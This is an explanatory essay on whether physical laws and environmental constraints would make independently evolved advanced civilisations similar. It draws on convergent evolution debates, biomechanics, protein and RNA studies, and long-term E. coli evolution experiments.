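# Whether Physical Laws and Environmental Constraints Make Advanced Civilisations Alike

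## What does it mean for a trait to recur across civilisations?

Convergence, or convergent evolution, is the independent origin of similar forms or functions in separate lineages. Dolphins, tuna and the extinct marine reptiles called ichthyosaurs all have streamlined bodies, though each group evolved fast swimming independently. Some biologists think such cases are so common, and the physics behind them so general, that life on other planets should resemble life on Earth. A few philosophers and people who study humanity's long-term future have extended this idea to civilisations, suggesting that species that build advanced technology, and their societies, may have much in common. Other biologists think most distinctively human traits came from accidents that no other planet would repeat.

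Whether a trait recurs depends on what counts as the same trait. A fast swimmer in an alien ocean would probably be streamlined, because water resists a moving body in the same way everywhere and a spindle shape reduces the drag. The palaeontologist George McGhee predicted that any large, fast swimmers in the ocean of Jupiter's moon Europa would look very similar to a porpoise or a shark. Powell and Mariscal (2015), in *Convergent evolution as natural experiment*, point out that the squid is also spindle-shaped but, apart from its eye, has little else in common with either animal. Fluid mechanics doesn't require a swimmer to have a backbone. Porpoises and sharks both have one because they descend from the same early vertebrates.

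Discussions of convergence usually contrast it with contingency, the dependence of an outcome on earlier events that could easily have gone otherwise. Powell and Mariscal call this radical contingency. They call an outcome "merely contingent" if it depends on any event that might not have happened, even a very probable one. Life on Earth is contingent on nucleic acids in this weaker sense, although nucleic acids may be common in the universe. Only radical contingency is in dispute. Contingency also depends on the starting point. Some feature of animals may be nearly certain once complex animals exist, even if the existence of complex animals is a fluke.

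A replay is an imagined or experimental rerun of evolution from an earlier starting point. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould made the idea famous. Blount, Lenski and Losos (2018), in *Contingency and determinism in evolution*, follow the philosopher John Beatty in distinguishing two versions of it in Gould's writing. The first restarts life from identical conditions to see whether chance alone changes the outcome. In the second, the starting conditions differ slightly, and the aim is to see how much this affects what evolves. Another planet is a harsher test than either, because its starting conditions may have almost nothing in common with Earth's.

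Finally, an advanced civilisation is a society with cumulative technology at least comparable to that of present-day humanity. Technology is cumulative when each generation builds on the techniques of the last. People who search for alien life sometimes classify societies by what a distant observer could detect rather than by what the societies can do. In the Space.com article *'Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence' Needs a New Name*, for example, the astronomer Jill Tarter defines technology as the ability to deliberately modify an environment in ways that someone could sense across interplanetary or interstellar distances.

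### Function, form and detail

A trait can recur at three levels. The broadest is function, or what the trait does, such as sensing things at a distance. The next is form, the general structure that performs the function, such as a lens that focuses an image. The most specific is detail, the particular parts and materials, such as the protein that makes the lens clear.

Whether hearing counts as a recurring trait depends on how specifically it is described. As a function, hearing is any specialised way of detecting sound vibrations and using them to guide behaviour, which would probably be useful in any noisy world full of moving animals. As a form, it might be a thin drum that vibrates in response to pressure waves. Powell and Mariscal report that insects have evolved such drums more than 20 times, on their bodies, wings and legs, and that vertebrates separately evolved a structurally similar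 ear. At the level of detail, the two kinds of ear differ because they are built by very different developmental machinery.

Protection against freezing follows the same pattern. Animals, plants, fungi and bacteria all have proteins that bind to ice, but these proteins evolved from different genes and have different structures. One specific molecule, antifreeze protein type II, has evolved only a handful of times. Still, details do sometimes recur, and Losos (2017) gives the example of caffeine in *Improbable Destinies*. Coffee, tea and cacao are not closely related, and a genetic comparison indicates that the ability to make caffeine most likely evolved separately in each.

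Each step down this scale, towards a more specific trait, can only lower the trait's probability or leave it unchanged. Everything with a focusing lens senses at a distance, for example, but not everything that senses at a distance has a focusing lens. More general predictions are safer but less informative. It is close to certain that alien organisms will keep their internal temperature within workable limits, but this tells us almost nothing about them. Nobody can assess a claim that other civilisations would be "like us" until its author says at which level of the scale the likeness holds.

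### The argument

The case for expecting similar civilisations has four premises.

1. The laws of physics and chemistry are the same everywhere.
2. Those laws leave only a few good solutions to the problems that living things commonly face.
3. Evolution can reach those solutions from many different starting points.
4. The home worlds of advanced civilisations pose similar problems.

If all four premises are true, advanced civilisations that arise independently should share many traits. Powell and Mariscal set out three claims close to the last three premises, but doubt that the usual lists of examples of convergence support those claims as well as enthusiasts think.

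Physicists and astronomers supply the evidence for the first premise, that physics and chemistry are the same everywhere. Light from distant galaxies carries the spectral marks of the same elements found on Earth. Biologists mostly take this premise as given. *The Origin of Life and Cellular Systems* (2025) assumes it, adds that organic molecules turn up in the cosmic material that reaches Earth, and infers that flying organisms elsewhere would need wings and seeing ones would need eyes. Few people would dispute the premise, but it alone tells us little about which traits will recur, since the laws of physics were the same on every continent and the platypus still evolved only once.

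The relevant evidence for the second premise comes from engineering and biomechanics. An engineer can calculate the drag on a body without knowing anything about its ancestry, and if the calculation has one clear optimum, that supports the premise. Klimentidis (2012), in *On the Limits of Diversity*, a review of McGhee's book on convergence, attributes repeated evolution to the finite number of ecological niches on the planet. The Cambridge palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris, the best-known defender of the whole argument, says in an article from the University of Cambridge that the possibilities open to evolution are more than astronomical in number and that only an infinitesimal fraction of them work. But an infinitesimal fraction of an astronomical number can still be a very large number, so the premise has to be checked problem by problem.

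The third premise is about history, and there is evidence on it from both nature and the laboratory. Blount and colleagues review an experiment in which 12 initially identical populations of the bacterium *Escherichia coli* evolved under identical conditions. Populations in such experiments often improve in similar ways. Yet after more than 65,000 generations, only one of the 12 had evolved the ability to grow on citrate in the presence of oxygen, and further replays showed that this ability depended on particular earlier mutations. Conway Morris (2010), in *Evolution*, argues that most other microbes can use citrate, and that *E. coli* in the wild can gain the ability from plasmids, small pieces of DNA that pass between bacteria. He concludes that the contingency in the experiment is genuine but "of only parochial relevance".

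That reply works for the question of whether citrate users will exist somewhere in a living world, but less well for whether a given lineage will become one. For many traits of civilisations, the second question matters more. A trait can be close to inevitable in a biosphere and still be missing from the species that develops advanced technology. Powered flight, for example, has evolved several times on Earth, but not in the only species to build an advanced civilisation.

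Blount and colleagues find that repetition is common among close relatives and becomes less likely as lineages accumulate differences. In more distant relatives, the same function can evolve in different forms. Woodpeckers and the aye-aye, a lemur, both find grubs in dead wood, dig down to them and pull them out, but the woodpecker uses its beak and the aye-aye uses its teeth and a long thin finger. Lineages on two planets would have no common history at all, so the third premise has to hold for unrelated lineages, which nobody has yet been able to test.

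Establishing the fourth premise requires evidence from astronomy and planetary science about what worlds exist, and some account of which of them could support the growth of technology. The premise is easy to overlook because it often appears only as a qualifying phrase. The palaeobiologist Matthew Wills, writing in The Conversation in 2016, expects alien "plants" to have leaves and branches for catching light, and expects large animals with external skeletons to collapse under their own weight when they moult. Both predictions are for Earth-like planets. Conway Morris likewise makes his forecasts for planets that neither boil nor freeze. The fossil record provides no evidence about how many civilisations come from planets of that kind.

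The third premise, as worded, is about bodies and brains. The matching claim for tools, institutions or values is that separate societies can arrive at the same solutions by invention and learning. Evidence for that claim has to come mainly from human history.

### The quantity at issue

What the two sides disagree about is the chance that an advanced civilisation, picked at random from all of them, has some trait T. To find it, take each kind of environment that civilisations come from, multiply the share of civilisations that come from it by the chance that a civilisation from there has the trait, and add up the results:

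P(T | C) = Σ_E P(E | C) × P(T | E, C)

Here C stands for being an advanced civilisation, and E ranges over the kinds of home environment. Each civilisation must fall under exactly one kind. The fourth premise is a claim about the first factor, P(E | C), and the other three bear on the second factor.

Some invented numbers show why both factors matter. Let T be an eye that forms images, and suppose civilisations come only from sunlit surfaces and dark oceans, with such eyes in 95% of the first group and 20% of the second. If 70% of civilisations come from sunlit surfaces, the total with such eyes is 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.2, or about 73%. If only 30% do, the total drops to about 43%, even though the biology of eyes is the same.

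The condition "given a civilisation" also matters because life as a whole could be far more varied than the civilisations it gives rise to. An environment's share of civilisations is proportional to how common it is multiplied by how often it produces a civilisation. Suppose dark oceans outnumber sunlit surfaces nine to one among inhabited worlds, but each sunlit surface is a hundred times as likely to produce a civilisation. Then 100 of every 109 civilisations, about 92%, come from sunlit surfaces.

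The same condition makes some similarities trivial. Any society with cumulative technology has a way of passing techniques from one generation to the next, so that trait has a probability of 1 by definition, and we would learn nothing about the universe from its recurrence. Civilisations can also vary a lot even when a trait is fairly probable. If 73% of civilisations have a trait and acquire it independently, only a little over half of all pairs will share it.

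### Gould, Conway Morris and the aliens

The present dispute goes back to Gould's *Wonderful Life* (1989), but the idea that life's course depends heavily on its past is older. The biologist Jacques Monod had already written that the biosphere is "compatible with first principles but not deducible from these principles", a line that *Fundamental constraints to the logic of living systems* (2024) quotes to explain the path-dependent view.

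The book is about the Burgess Shale, a fossil site in British Columbia that preserves soft-bodied sea animals from more than 500 million years ago. They lived soon after the Cambrian explosion, a rapid diversification in which most major animal groups first appear as fossils. Gould counted over twenty basic designs of arthropod, the group that includes insects and crabs, and four of them survived. He also counted perhaps fifteen or more other anatomies that fitted no living group. He saw no sign that the survivors were better built than the rest.

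Gould proposed rewinding "life's tape" to the Burgess seas and letting it run again. If the survivors had won on merit, the same ones would win every time, whereas if they had been lucky, each replay would produce a different set. There are more than 17 trillion ways to choose ten survivors from a hundred designs. Gould suspected luck, though he allowed that some groups may have had an edge, and he doubted that a million replays would bring back anything like *Homo sapiens*. But the 17 trillion counts possible sets of survivors, and many different sets could fill the same roles.

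Gould thought some features of life were predictable. He suspected that the origin of life on Earth was virtually inevitable. He accepted that large organisms must differ in shape from small ones, because volume grows faster than surface area, and that mobile animals would tend to have matching left and right sides. He thought physical laws set the "channels" in which organisms evolve, but that these channels are very broad. They specify at most symmetrical animals with repeated parts, and leave open whether there will be arthropods or vertebrates. He could have accepted that the alien swimmer would be streamlined without accepting that it would have a backbone. The trait that matters most for civilisations is self-conscious intelligence, and he took no side on whether it was predictable in any form. "I simply do not know", he wrote, adding that it had never come close to evolving a second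 time on Earth.

Much of Gould's evidence came from Conway Morris, one of the heroes of Gould's book, who had described many of the strangest Burgess animals as a young man. Conway Morris later reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Losos attributes this partly to later fossils and closer study, which have let researchers place several of the oddities in known groups. *Hallucigenia*, once famous for its strangeness, appears to be related to living velvet worms. In *The Crucible of Creation* (1998), Conway Morris accepted that contingency was real but dismissed it as trivial. By 2010 he was arguing that convergence is ubiquitous and that evolution has "surprisingly few choices".

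The palaeontologist Mike Foote thought the two were partly talking past each other. In *Contingency and Convergence* (1998), he explains that a replay might not bring back cone snails, which stun their prey with toxins, but would probably bring back predators on the sea floor. A function can recur even if its details do not, so no one has to choose between the two views. Foote suggested measuring contingency by comparing how long conditions have suited a property with how long the property has existed. A long delay points to contingency. By this measure, reefs are moderately contingent and consciousness is highly contingent. Conway Morris had called large, fast filter-feeders rather inevitable, and Foote asked why, in that case, whales or anything like them took so long to appear. Foote acknowledged that it is hard to decide when conditions were suitable.

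Losos has a different objection, that lists of examples cannot settle the matter. He points out that there are also many counterexamples, such as the kangaroo, which fills the role of deer and bison but looks like neither, and the elephant, whose way of life evolved only once. Counting the times a trait evolved means little without also counting the times it could have evolved but did not.

Conway Morris extended the argument beyond Earth in *Predicting extraterrestrials* (2011), which called life on Earth an excellent guide to alien biospheres, from their molecules up to intelligence and consciousness. That same year, as Live Science's *Study* reported, he wrote that intelligent aliens, if they exist, "will look just like us". According to the University of Cambridge, his later book *The Runes of Evolution* adds that any Earth-like planet should evolve shark-like predators, pitcher plants,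 mangroves and mushrooms. These forecasts are much more specific than claims about function, and the support for them weakens as they become more detailed. Wills points to the human hand, which has five digits because early four-limbed ancestors evolved five, while close relatives of theirs had seven or eight.

*Alternative Pathways in Astrobiology* (2024) concludes that only data on extraterrestrial life can resolve the debate. That seems right for the debate as a whole, but much of the second and third premises can be studied on Earth, one trait at a time. Long-term strategists care about the answer because it could affect how much preventing human extinction matters to the very long-run future. In *The Convergent Path to the Stars*, Riché takes seriously the possibility that the founders of space-faring civilisations (those that spread beyond their home systems) are much alike wherever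 they arise. If they are, others might use the resources of space much as humanity would, and preventing human extinction could matter less than it otherwise appears to.

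## How do physical laws narrow what evolution can build?

The argument's second premise is that physics leaves only a few good solutions to the problems living things commonly face. Physics can limit evolution to different degrees. It can rule out a design because nothing built that way could survive. It can permit several designs but make one much better than the rest, as the drag of water does for fast swimmers. Or it can leave several designs about equally good.

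Physical laws can rule out some designs, but thousands may remain. We can predict a particular form only where one design is left or one clearly outperforms the rest. Where several work equally well, the result depends on chance or on the traits a lineage already had.

Almost all amino acids, the small molecules that link up into proteins, can exist in left-handed and right-handed versions that are mirror images of each other. Life on Earth builds its proteins from the left-handed ones, but as far as anyone can tell from the chemistry, an organism with every molecule reversed would work just as well. A lineage can't reverse its molecules one at a time, because the reversed parts would no longer fit the others. Once early cells were using one version, perhaps by chance, their descendants had to keep it. This is an example of lock-in, in which an early step becomes too disruptive to undo.

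McGhee's book on convergence, subtitled *Limited Forms Most Beautiful*, argues that several kinds of constraint limit the forms life can take, so unrelated lineages keep arriving at the same ones. Klimentidis gives the example of trees, which arose independently in nine lineages of plants. McGhee also asks whether life elsewhere could use right-handed amino acids, silicon instead of carbon, or a genetic code without DNA's four bases. Repeated forms are less help in answering these questions, because all known life shares one basic chemistry and there are no independent cases to compare. A form that has never evolved could be impossible, inferior, or possible but inaccessible to evolution from existing forms.

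### Forced moves and good tricks

In *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995), the philosopher Daniel Dennett borrows the term "forced move" from chess, where it means the only move that avoids disaster, even though the rules allow others. He thinks evolution has forced moves too. Complex molecules break down over time, so any living thing has to take in energy and fresh materials to repair itself. It also needs a boundary, or it would waste effort maintaining its surroundings. What it eats could differ greatly from one planet to another.

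Dennett calls a design a Good Trick if it is good enough for lineages to find it repeatedly, even if some manage without it. Vision is an example. Plants do fine without eyes, but a moving animal in a well-lit world has a lot to gain from them. Dennett expects that if evolution were replayed a thousand times, one lineage or another would keep finding the Good Tricks.

Forced moves and Good Tricks support predictions about other planets only if they have what Dennett calls deep reasons, which come from physics, mathematics or logic. Shallow reasons are historical, as with the QWERTY keyboard, which had a sound engineering rationale when typewriter makers adopted it but long outlasted that rationale. Keyboard makers today have little choice but to use it, whereas a civilisation without our history of typewriters would not face that pressure. Dennett thinks that most regularities in biology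 have both kinds of reason.

Dennett distinguishes necessary features from historical accidents by asking how many other designs would have worked as well. He would expect intelligent aliens to share our arithmetic, but he would be flabbergasted if they wrote it with our numerals, because a vast number of other shapes would do. The test depends on how well we know the alternatives. Having five fingers looks like a historical accident to him, but he admits that five may have some advantage nobody has worked out.

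### Size, weight and gravity

Some physical limits follow from simple geometry. For example, if an animal weighs 100 kg and its legs have a total cross-section of 50 square centimetres, each square centimetre supports 2 kg. If the animal's length, width and height all double while its shape and materials stay the same, its volume rises eightfold (2 × 2 × 2), and so does its weight, to 800 kg. The cross-section of its legs rises only fourfold (2 × 2), to 200 square centimetres, so each square centimetre has to support 4 kg.

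To bring the load back to 2 kg per square centimetre, the larger animal's legs need a cross-section of 400 square centimetres, eight times the original. They must then be √8, or about 2.8, times as thick but only twice as long, which makes them about 40% thicker in proportion to their length. An animal ten times as long as the original would need legs more than three times as thick in proportion.

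Stronger gravity, like greater size, increases the load on an animal's legs. For animals of the same shape and density, the load on each square centimetre of leg is proportional to length multiplied by the strength of gravity. On a planet with twice Earth's gravity, an animal of unchanged size would need legs about 40% thicker. On Mars, where gravity is 38% of Earth's, an animal could be about 2.6 times as long as one of the same proportions on Earth, with the same load per square centimetre of leg. These estimates leave out bending, the shock of running and the extra weight of thicker legs.

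Physical laws rule out an elephant-sized gazelle with a gazelle's slender proportions, at least in Earth's gravity and with ordinary bone, but they allow several other designs. A heavy animal could have thicker legs, more legs, straighter legs or stronger bones, or it could live in water, which would support most of its weight. We can predict thick legs only for a large land animal that stands on a few supports made of something like bone.

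### Cockell's cases

The astrobiologist Charles Cockell makes a much stronger claim in *The laws of life* (2017), arguing that physics confines life to a few forms at every scale, from whole bodies down to the electrons that power cells. In his view, what biologists call convergent evolution is often just convergence through physical laws. Apart from wings, he relies mainly on four cases.

Cockell explains why animals have legs and not wheels with an argument the anatomist Michael LaBarbera made in 1983. A wheel cannot get over an obstacle taller than its own radius unless something lifts it, so ground that is smooth for a cart is very rough for anything the size of an ant. Wheels also waste energy on soft ground, and on sand the rolling resistance can be ten times as high as on concrete. Cockell concludes that physics would favour legs on any planet with cracks and bumps.

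The rival explanation is that animals could not evolve wheels even where wheels would be useful. Wolchover's *Why Don't Any Animals Have Wheels?* quotes the biologist Richard Dawkins on the difficulty of supplying a freely spinning organ with blood vessels and nerves that don't get tied in knots. Muscles also cannot drive a wheel directly, because they attach to both sides of a joint. On this account, the ancestors of large animals came to depend on muscles and vessels early, which has kept their descendants from evolving wheels.

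LaBarbera thought that organisms use rotation wherever it is feasible, according to Science Musings' *The nature of the wheel is just not in our nature*. The essay describes a small crustacean, *Nannosquilla decemspinosa*, whose legs are too short for walking on land. When waves throw it onto a beach in Panama, it moves by backward somersaults, rolling along the hard sand for nearly half of each turn. Many bacteria swim by spinning a tail with a true rotary motor. But these examples fit the rival explanation equally well, because the crustacean rolls its whole body and so needs no axle, and a bacterium is too small to need blood vessels.

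LaBarbera's argument shows that legs beat wheels on rough ground, but not how many legs an animal should have or that legs are better than slithering. The advantage over wheels disappears when someone flattens the ground. Wheeled vehicles were common in the Middle East and North Africa under the Roman Empire, but when the roads decayed, people there went back to camels.

Cockell's case for carbon is stronger. Carbon atoms form stable single, double and triple bonds with each other and bond to many other elements, and exchanging one bonded atom for another takes little energy. Silicon is just below carbon in the periodic table, but it is more reactive and forms long, stable chains less readily. With oxygen it forms silicates, which are so stable that they mostly form rocks.

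Carbon forms complex molecules much more readily than silicon, which suggests that life's use of carbon is not just an early accident that later became impossible to change. Silicon is far more abundant than carbon in Earth's crust, but in four and a half billion years its chemistry there has produced only minerals, glasses and similar materials. Meanwhile, complex carbon compounds form in clouds between the stars, and meteorites carry sugars, amino acids and some of the components of the genetic code. No living thing made these compounds, so an accident in life's early history cannot explain them. Chemists have made chains and cages containing silicon in the laboratory, which suggests that physics does not forbid complex silicon chemistry.

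The third case is proteins. With 20 amino acids to choose from at each position, a chain of 200 could have about 10^260 different sequences. Yet whatever the sequence, sections of the chain fold into very few shapes, chiefly a coil called the alpha-helix and a pleated arrangement called the beta-sheet, which proteins combine in four main ways. Cockell suspects that thermodynamics limits the shapes, because a chain tends to settle into its lowest-energy state and only a limited number of arrangements are stable. He favours this over the lock-in explanation, which he also describes, in which early life found a few shapes that worked and kept using them.

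Physics and shared ancestry could each explain different features of proteins. The hydrogen bonds that hold a coil or a sheet together would form in any suitable chain of amino acids, whatever its ancestry, so physics probably accounts for these basic shapes. The larger arrangements are harder to judge because the proteins in the comparison come from organisms that share ancestors. The physical explanation also depends on life using chains of amino acids in the first place.

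Cockell also thinks physics may explain why life uses its particular 20 amino acids out of the hundreds that exist. The 20 cover a broad range of size, electric charge and tendency to repel water, which suggests that they are not a random selection. But a set can be much better than a random one without being the only good one. If 200 amino acids had been available to early life, for example, there would have been about 1.6 × 10^27 possible sets of 20. Even if only one set in a trillion were as good as ours, there would be more than a thousand trillion such sets, so physics could rule out nearly every set without determining which one life uses.

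The last case is how life gets its energy. Cells take electrons from food or some other source and pass them along a series of proteins in a membrane. These proteins use the electrons' energy to pump protons across the membrane. The protons flow back through an enzyme, turning part of it, and this rotation drives the enzyme to make ATP, the molecule that carries energy around the cell. Cockell argues that life anywhere would probably get its energy from electrons, because fusion takes too much energy to start and the radiation from nuclear decay damages molecules. The argument is convincing but not very informative, because every chemical reaction rearranges electrons, which makes the prediction little more specific than that life will run on chemistry.

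It is less clear that life elsewhere would pump protons across membranes. The lock-in explanation is that an early ancestor evolved this method and passed it down, in which case its presence throughout life on Earth counts as a single observation. Fermentation makes ATP without proton pumping, so pumping isn't a forced move. It may well be a Good Trick, though, because the same basic machinery works with many sources of energy. Some bacteria use sulfate where we use oxygen, and others feed on iron, hydrogen or ammonia. Some organisms pump sodium ions instead of protons, so the two seem to work about equally well.

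Cockell later extended the argument in a book, *Equations of Life*. Air & Space Magazine's review of the book, *How Fundamental Physics Shapes the Diversity of Life*, takes the argument to mean that an alien animal might well remind us of a cow, a raven or even a human. None of the four cases supports that, because animals as different as crabs and cows all have legs, carbon chemistry, folded proteins and electron-powered cells. The reviewer questions Cockell's expectation that life elsewhere will use water as its solvent, asking why methanol, which has many of the same properties, would not work.

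### Forms that mutation finds first

A form can also recur because mutation produces it often, which has little to do with how well it works. Selection can act only on the variants that arise, and some arise far more often than others. The physicist Ard Louis and colleagues have studied this in RNA, a relative of DNA that can carry genetic information and also speed up chemical reactions in the cell. An RNA molecule is a chain built from four kinds of unit, which folds back on itself where units pair up. The pattern of pairs largely determines the molecule's shape, and a great many sequences can fold into the same pattern.

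Dingle, Schaper and Louis (2015), in *The structure of the genotype-phenotype map*, used folding software to estimate how many RNA sequences produce each shape. For chains of 20 units, there are about a trillion sequences but only 11,218 folded shapes, and 5% of the shapes account for 58% of the sequences. For chains of 55 units, about 0.1% of the four trillion possible shapes account for roughly three-quarters of all sequences, so a shape in this group has, on average, about 3,000 times as many sequences as one outside it.

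Random mutation will usually produce a common shape long before a rare one. In the simulations in *The arrival of the frequent* (Schaper and Louis, 2014), a common shape could take over a population even when mutation could have produced a fitter but rarer one.

Natural RNA shows the same bias. Dingle and colleagues compared their results with a database of RNA molecules from living things and found that the natural shapes closely matched those they got by picking sequences at random, and were quite unlike those they would have got by picking shapes at random. Selection still played a part, since many of these molecules have important jobs. The researchers suggest that many of the common shapes are good enough for those jobs, and that selection then refines the sequence.

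Dingle and colleagues' best example is the hammerhead ribozyme, an RNA molecule that cuts itself. It occurs in all the major divisions of life, and it appeared repeatedly when experimenters started with random RNA and selected for self-cutting. It has three stems, or paired stretches, which is close to the most common number for a random sequence of its length, while the average across all possible shapes is about ten. It may therefore recur because shapes like it are common among random sequences, not because it is the best design. The researchers think an efficient ribozyme with ten stems is probably possible but that evolution would almost never find it. Nobody has made one to check, and the calculations cover only the pattern of base pairs, a simplified description of a molecule's shape.

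If they are right, much repeated evolution is weaker evidence for the second premise than it seems. Biologists often infer from repetition that few good solutions exist, but there may be other good solutions that are harder for evolution to find. This difference may not matter for predicting what will evolve on other worlds, provided the same solutions are easy to find there.

Dingle and colleagues expect very similar molecular shapes to return in a replay of evolution "as long as RNA graces the replay", but life based on a different chain molecule would probably have its own common shapes. A bias towards some outcomes over others is more likely to be general. Srivastava, Bank and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution as fitness landscape navigation*, report that very different systems share such a bias, and that one reason may be that some parts of a genetic sequence have no effect on the result.

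According to an argument from information theory, simple and symmetrical forms have an advantage because they need fewer instructions. For example, an instruction to repeat one body segment ten times can be much shorter than instructions for ten different segments, and random changes are more likely to produce a short instruction than a long one. In one computer model of leaf development, a similar bias towards simple shapes could explain trends in leaf evolution without any selection. The reasoning should apply wherever random changes alter inherited instructions and a regular process turns those instructions into bodies, even without RNA or carbon. Life with another biochemistry would therefore probably also tend towards simple, repetitive forms, though so far the evidence comes only from Earth's molecules and from computer models.

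### Can evolution reach the best designs?

Evolution may not reach a design even when physics makes it much better than the alternatives. Selection favours small changes that help immediately, and it has to work with the body an organism already has. In 1932 the geneticist Sewall Wright pictured the problem as a landscape in which height represents fitness. A population climbs the nearest hill and may get stuck there, because every route to a higher hill first leads down. A partly evolved wheel, for example, would probably make an organism less fit than having no wheel.

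Biologists can now measure small pieces of such landscapes. Srivastava and colleagues describe a 2006 experiment on five mutations that together make a bacterial enzyme much better at resisting an antibiotic. The five can occur in 120 orders, but every step increases resistance in only 18 of them, so natural selection could still reach the peak, though not by most of the direct routes.

Larger studies support a more general reply to Wright, which is that a real gene can change in so many ways that evolution can often get around a blocked route. One study of an enzyme called DHFR found a fitness landscape with many peaks, but uphill routes from the same very large region led to nearly all the high ones. Even in a model that assigns fitness to sequences at random, a population can climb to the average peak from about 53% of starting points when the sequences are long and each position has four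 possible units.

But a population does not always take the best route. Uphill routes from the same starting point can lead to a low peak or a high one. In one set of model landscapes, allowing more variants at each position opened up more routes to the highest peak but made a population less likely to reach it. Theorists have also constructed landscapes with a single peak that would take longer than the age of the universe to climb, although nobody knows if anything similar exists in nature. The measured landscapes mostly cover single genes, whereas the inherited designs that matter most for convergence, such as the vertebrate skeleton, involve many genes.

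Dennett's answer to lock-in depends on there being many lineages. If one gets stuck, another with a different starting point may not, and the lineages that survive will tend to find the Good Tricks. His example is the kiwi, which evolved in New Zealand without mammals to compete with and came to resemble them in a surprising number of ways. Its ancestry kept it a bird, with feathers, a beak and eggs, but did not prevent it from living much as a small mammal does.

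## When is repeated evolution on Earth evidence about other worlds?

All known life comes from a single origin. Every organism studied so far uses some version of the same genetic code and makes its proteins with ribosomes, molecular machines whose core is the same in bacteria and people. Life from separate origins would be very unlikely to share both. We therefore have only one example of life, which can't show us which of its features are necessary and which are accidents.

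Defenders of convergence think they can get around this single-sample problem. They argue that if streamlined bodies evolved separately in many lineages, each lineage is in effect an experiment, so Earth provides many. Powell and Mariscal agree that some of these natural experiments are valid, but they think many are not, because lineages with shared ancestors are less independent than they look.

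A second origin of life on Earth would directly enlarge the sample. All known life is related, but Cleland (2019) points out in *A Shadow Biosphere* that biologists have little reason to rule out unrelated life here. Microbes from another origin could be easy to miss because standard genetic tests detect only organisms with familiar genes. Nobody had found any by late 2026.

### What convergence has to show

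A repeated trait supports predictions about other worlds only if it is evidence for the last three premises of the argument for similar civilisations: the problem it solves is widespread, few solutions exist, and evolution can reach them whatever a lineage has inherited. Powell and Mariscal argue that many well-known cases of repeated evolution support none of the three.

Gould's own example was the maxilliped, a feeding limb that crustaceans have repeatedly evolved from their front walking legs, each time through the same inherited developmental pathway. An animal without a row of jointed legs would not have this solution available and might not face the same problem. Although the repetition is informative about crustaceans, it is poor evidence about animals with other body plans.

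Powell and Mariscal call repeated evolution "Gouldian repetition" when it depends on inherited developmental machinery that could easily have been different. They call all other repeated evolution "true convergence", including cases where the lineages share machinery that isn't an accident of history. They suggest that the hammerhead ribozyme, a self-cutting RNA molecule, may be a true convergence even though mutation is biased towards it, because the bias could come from the general way that sequences produce shapes.

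Gould thought evolution would repeat itself within groups that share a body plan (Gouldian repetitions), and that the body plans themselves were accidents. In his book on convergence, McGhee sets out to refute the view that evolution never repeats itself, which Gould almost certainly did not hold.

The usual lists of convergent traits mix both kinds together, which Powell and Mariscal call the lumping problem. For example, flowers specialised for pollination by beetles have evolved more than 20 times, and insects and spiders have evolved to look like ants more than 70 times. But if beetles and ants are accidents, neither trait will evolve on a planet without them. The repeated evolution of ant mimicry might still show that mimicry in general is likely to evolve. Gould could have accepted that, since it leaves open what the mimics or their models would look like.

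### Three tests

Powell and Mariscal propose judging each case of repeated evolution by its specificity (how much detail the description of the trait contains), independence (how little inherited developmental machinery the separate origins share) and scope (how common the conditions are under which the trait tends to evolve). A case that scores highly on all three is strong evidence against Gould's view, and they place image-forming eyes in that group.

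Independence is the hardest to measure. Biologists often estimate it from the distance between two lineages on the evolutionary tree, but this can mislead because of deep homology, where very distant relatives use machinery inherited from a common ancestor in traits that otherwise evolved separately. A better method is to disable a shared gene and see what happens to the trait. Two lineages will almost always share some machinery, so the important question is whether it causes the features that make their traits alike.

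The rarest condition a trait requires limits how widely the trait can occur. Beetle-pollinated flowers have evolved far more times than vessels for carrying water, but they require beetles, while vessels depend on the physics of moving water through a body, which is the same everywhere.

The streamlined body does well on two of the tests, independence and scope. Squid and fish evolved it separately, on very different body plans. It requires only a fluid to swim in and a body firm enough to hold its shape. But "streamlined" is not a very specific description. Dolphins and ichthyosaurs resemble each other more closely, but their resemblance is less independent because both are vertebrates.

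Hummingbird flowers are red, trumpet-shaped, odourless and full of nectar. This fairly specific combination has evolved nearly 20 times, but always in closely related groups of plants, and it is useful only where there are birds that feed on nectar. Live birth is much better evidence about what might happen on other worlds, because it has evolved more than twice as often, in much more distantly related animals and through very different mechanisms.

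The *Anolis* lizards of the Caribbean are probably the best-known natural experiment of this kind. They have evolved similar sets of forms on separate islands, each suited to a particular part of the habitat, with leg length matching the width of the perches they use. Losos and the philosopher John Beatty took this repetition as evidence against Gould. Powell and Mariscal reply that the lizards' development is not independent, even though the islands are isolated, because all the lineages began with nearly the same body and the same ways of changing it. The lizards are good evidence of how an anole would evolve on another Caribbean island, but weak evidence of how life would evolve on a planet without such an ancestor.

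Another difficulty, as Losos had argued, is that some lineages had the opportunity to evolve a trait and did not. Powell and Mariscal think such failures are irrelevant to whether the trait would appear at all in another history of life, because a few true convergences can show that it probably would, even if most lineages never evolve it. This seems right about whether a trait would appear somewhere in a biosphere, but not about whether the one lineage that develops advanced technology would have it.

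The tests also explain how people can use the same animal to support opposite conclusions. Dennett presented the kiwi as a bird that had come to live like a small mammal. Blount and colleagues list it among the types that evolved only once, and describe New Zealand's ecosystem, with its flightless parrots, giant snails and lack of native land mammals other than bats, as unlike any other. Both descriptions of the kiwi are accurate, because its way of life recurs if described broadly enough but its anatomy does not.

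### Replays in the laboratory

Microbiologists now routinely run small versions of the replay that Gould thought nobody could carry out. The longest began in 1988, when Richard Lenski started 12 populations of *E. coli* from a single clone. Each day, researchers transfer a hundredth of each population into fresh medium with a limited supply of glucose, the bacteria's food. Every 500 generations, they freeze samples that they can revive later.

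Blount and colleagues report that all 12 populations came to grow faster, form larger cells and have much higher fitness in this medium. Many of the same genes mutated in several populations, though rarely at exactly the same point in the DNA. But half of the populations evolved much higher mutation rates, and populations that did equally well on glucose often differed in how well they did on other foods.

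The medium also contains citrate. Only one population evolved the ability to grow on it, after more than 31,000 generations, and its numbers then rose several-fold. To trace the earlier mutations behind this ability, Blount and colleagues revived cells from 16 points in the population's history and reran its evolution thousands of times. Only cells from generation 20,000 or later evolved the ability again, so at least one preparatory mutation must have appeared by then.

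Later experiments showed how much the order of events mattered. Growing on citrate would have been slightly useful to the original bacteria, but the rare mutants that could do it could not compete with others that were rapidly getting better at using glucose. Those improvements then made the ability to grow on citrate harmful. Further mutations, some of which apparently helped the bacteria use acetate, a waste product, made it slightly useful again. By this time, large improvements were no longer sweeping through the population, so the citrate users survived long enough for other mutations to make the ability highly beneficial.

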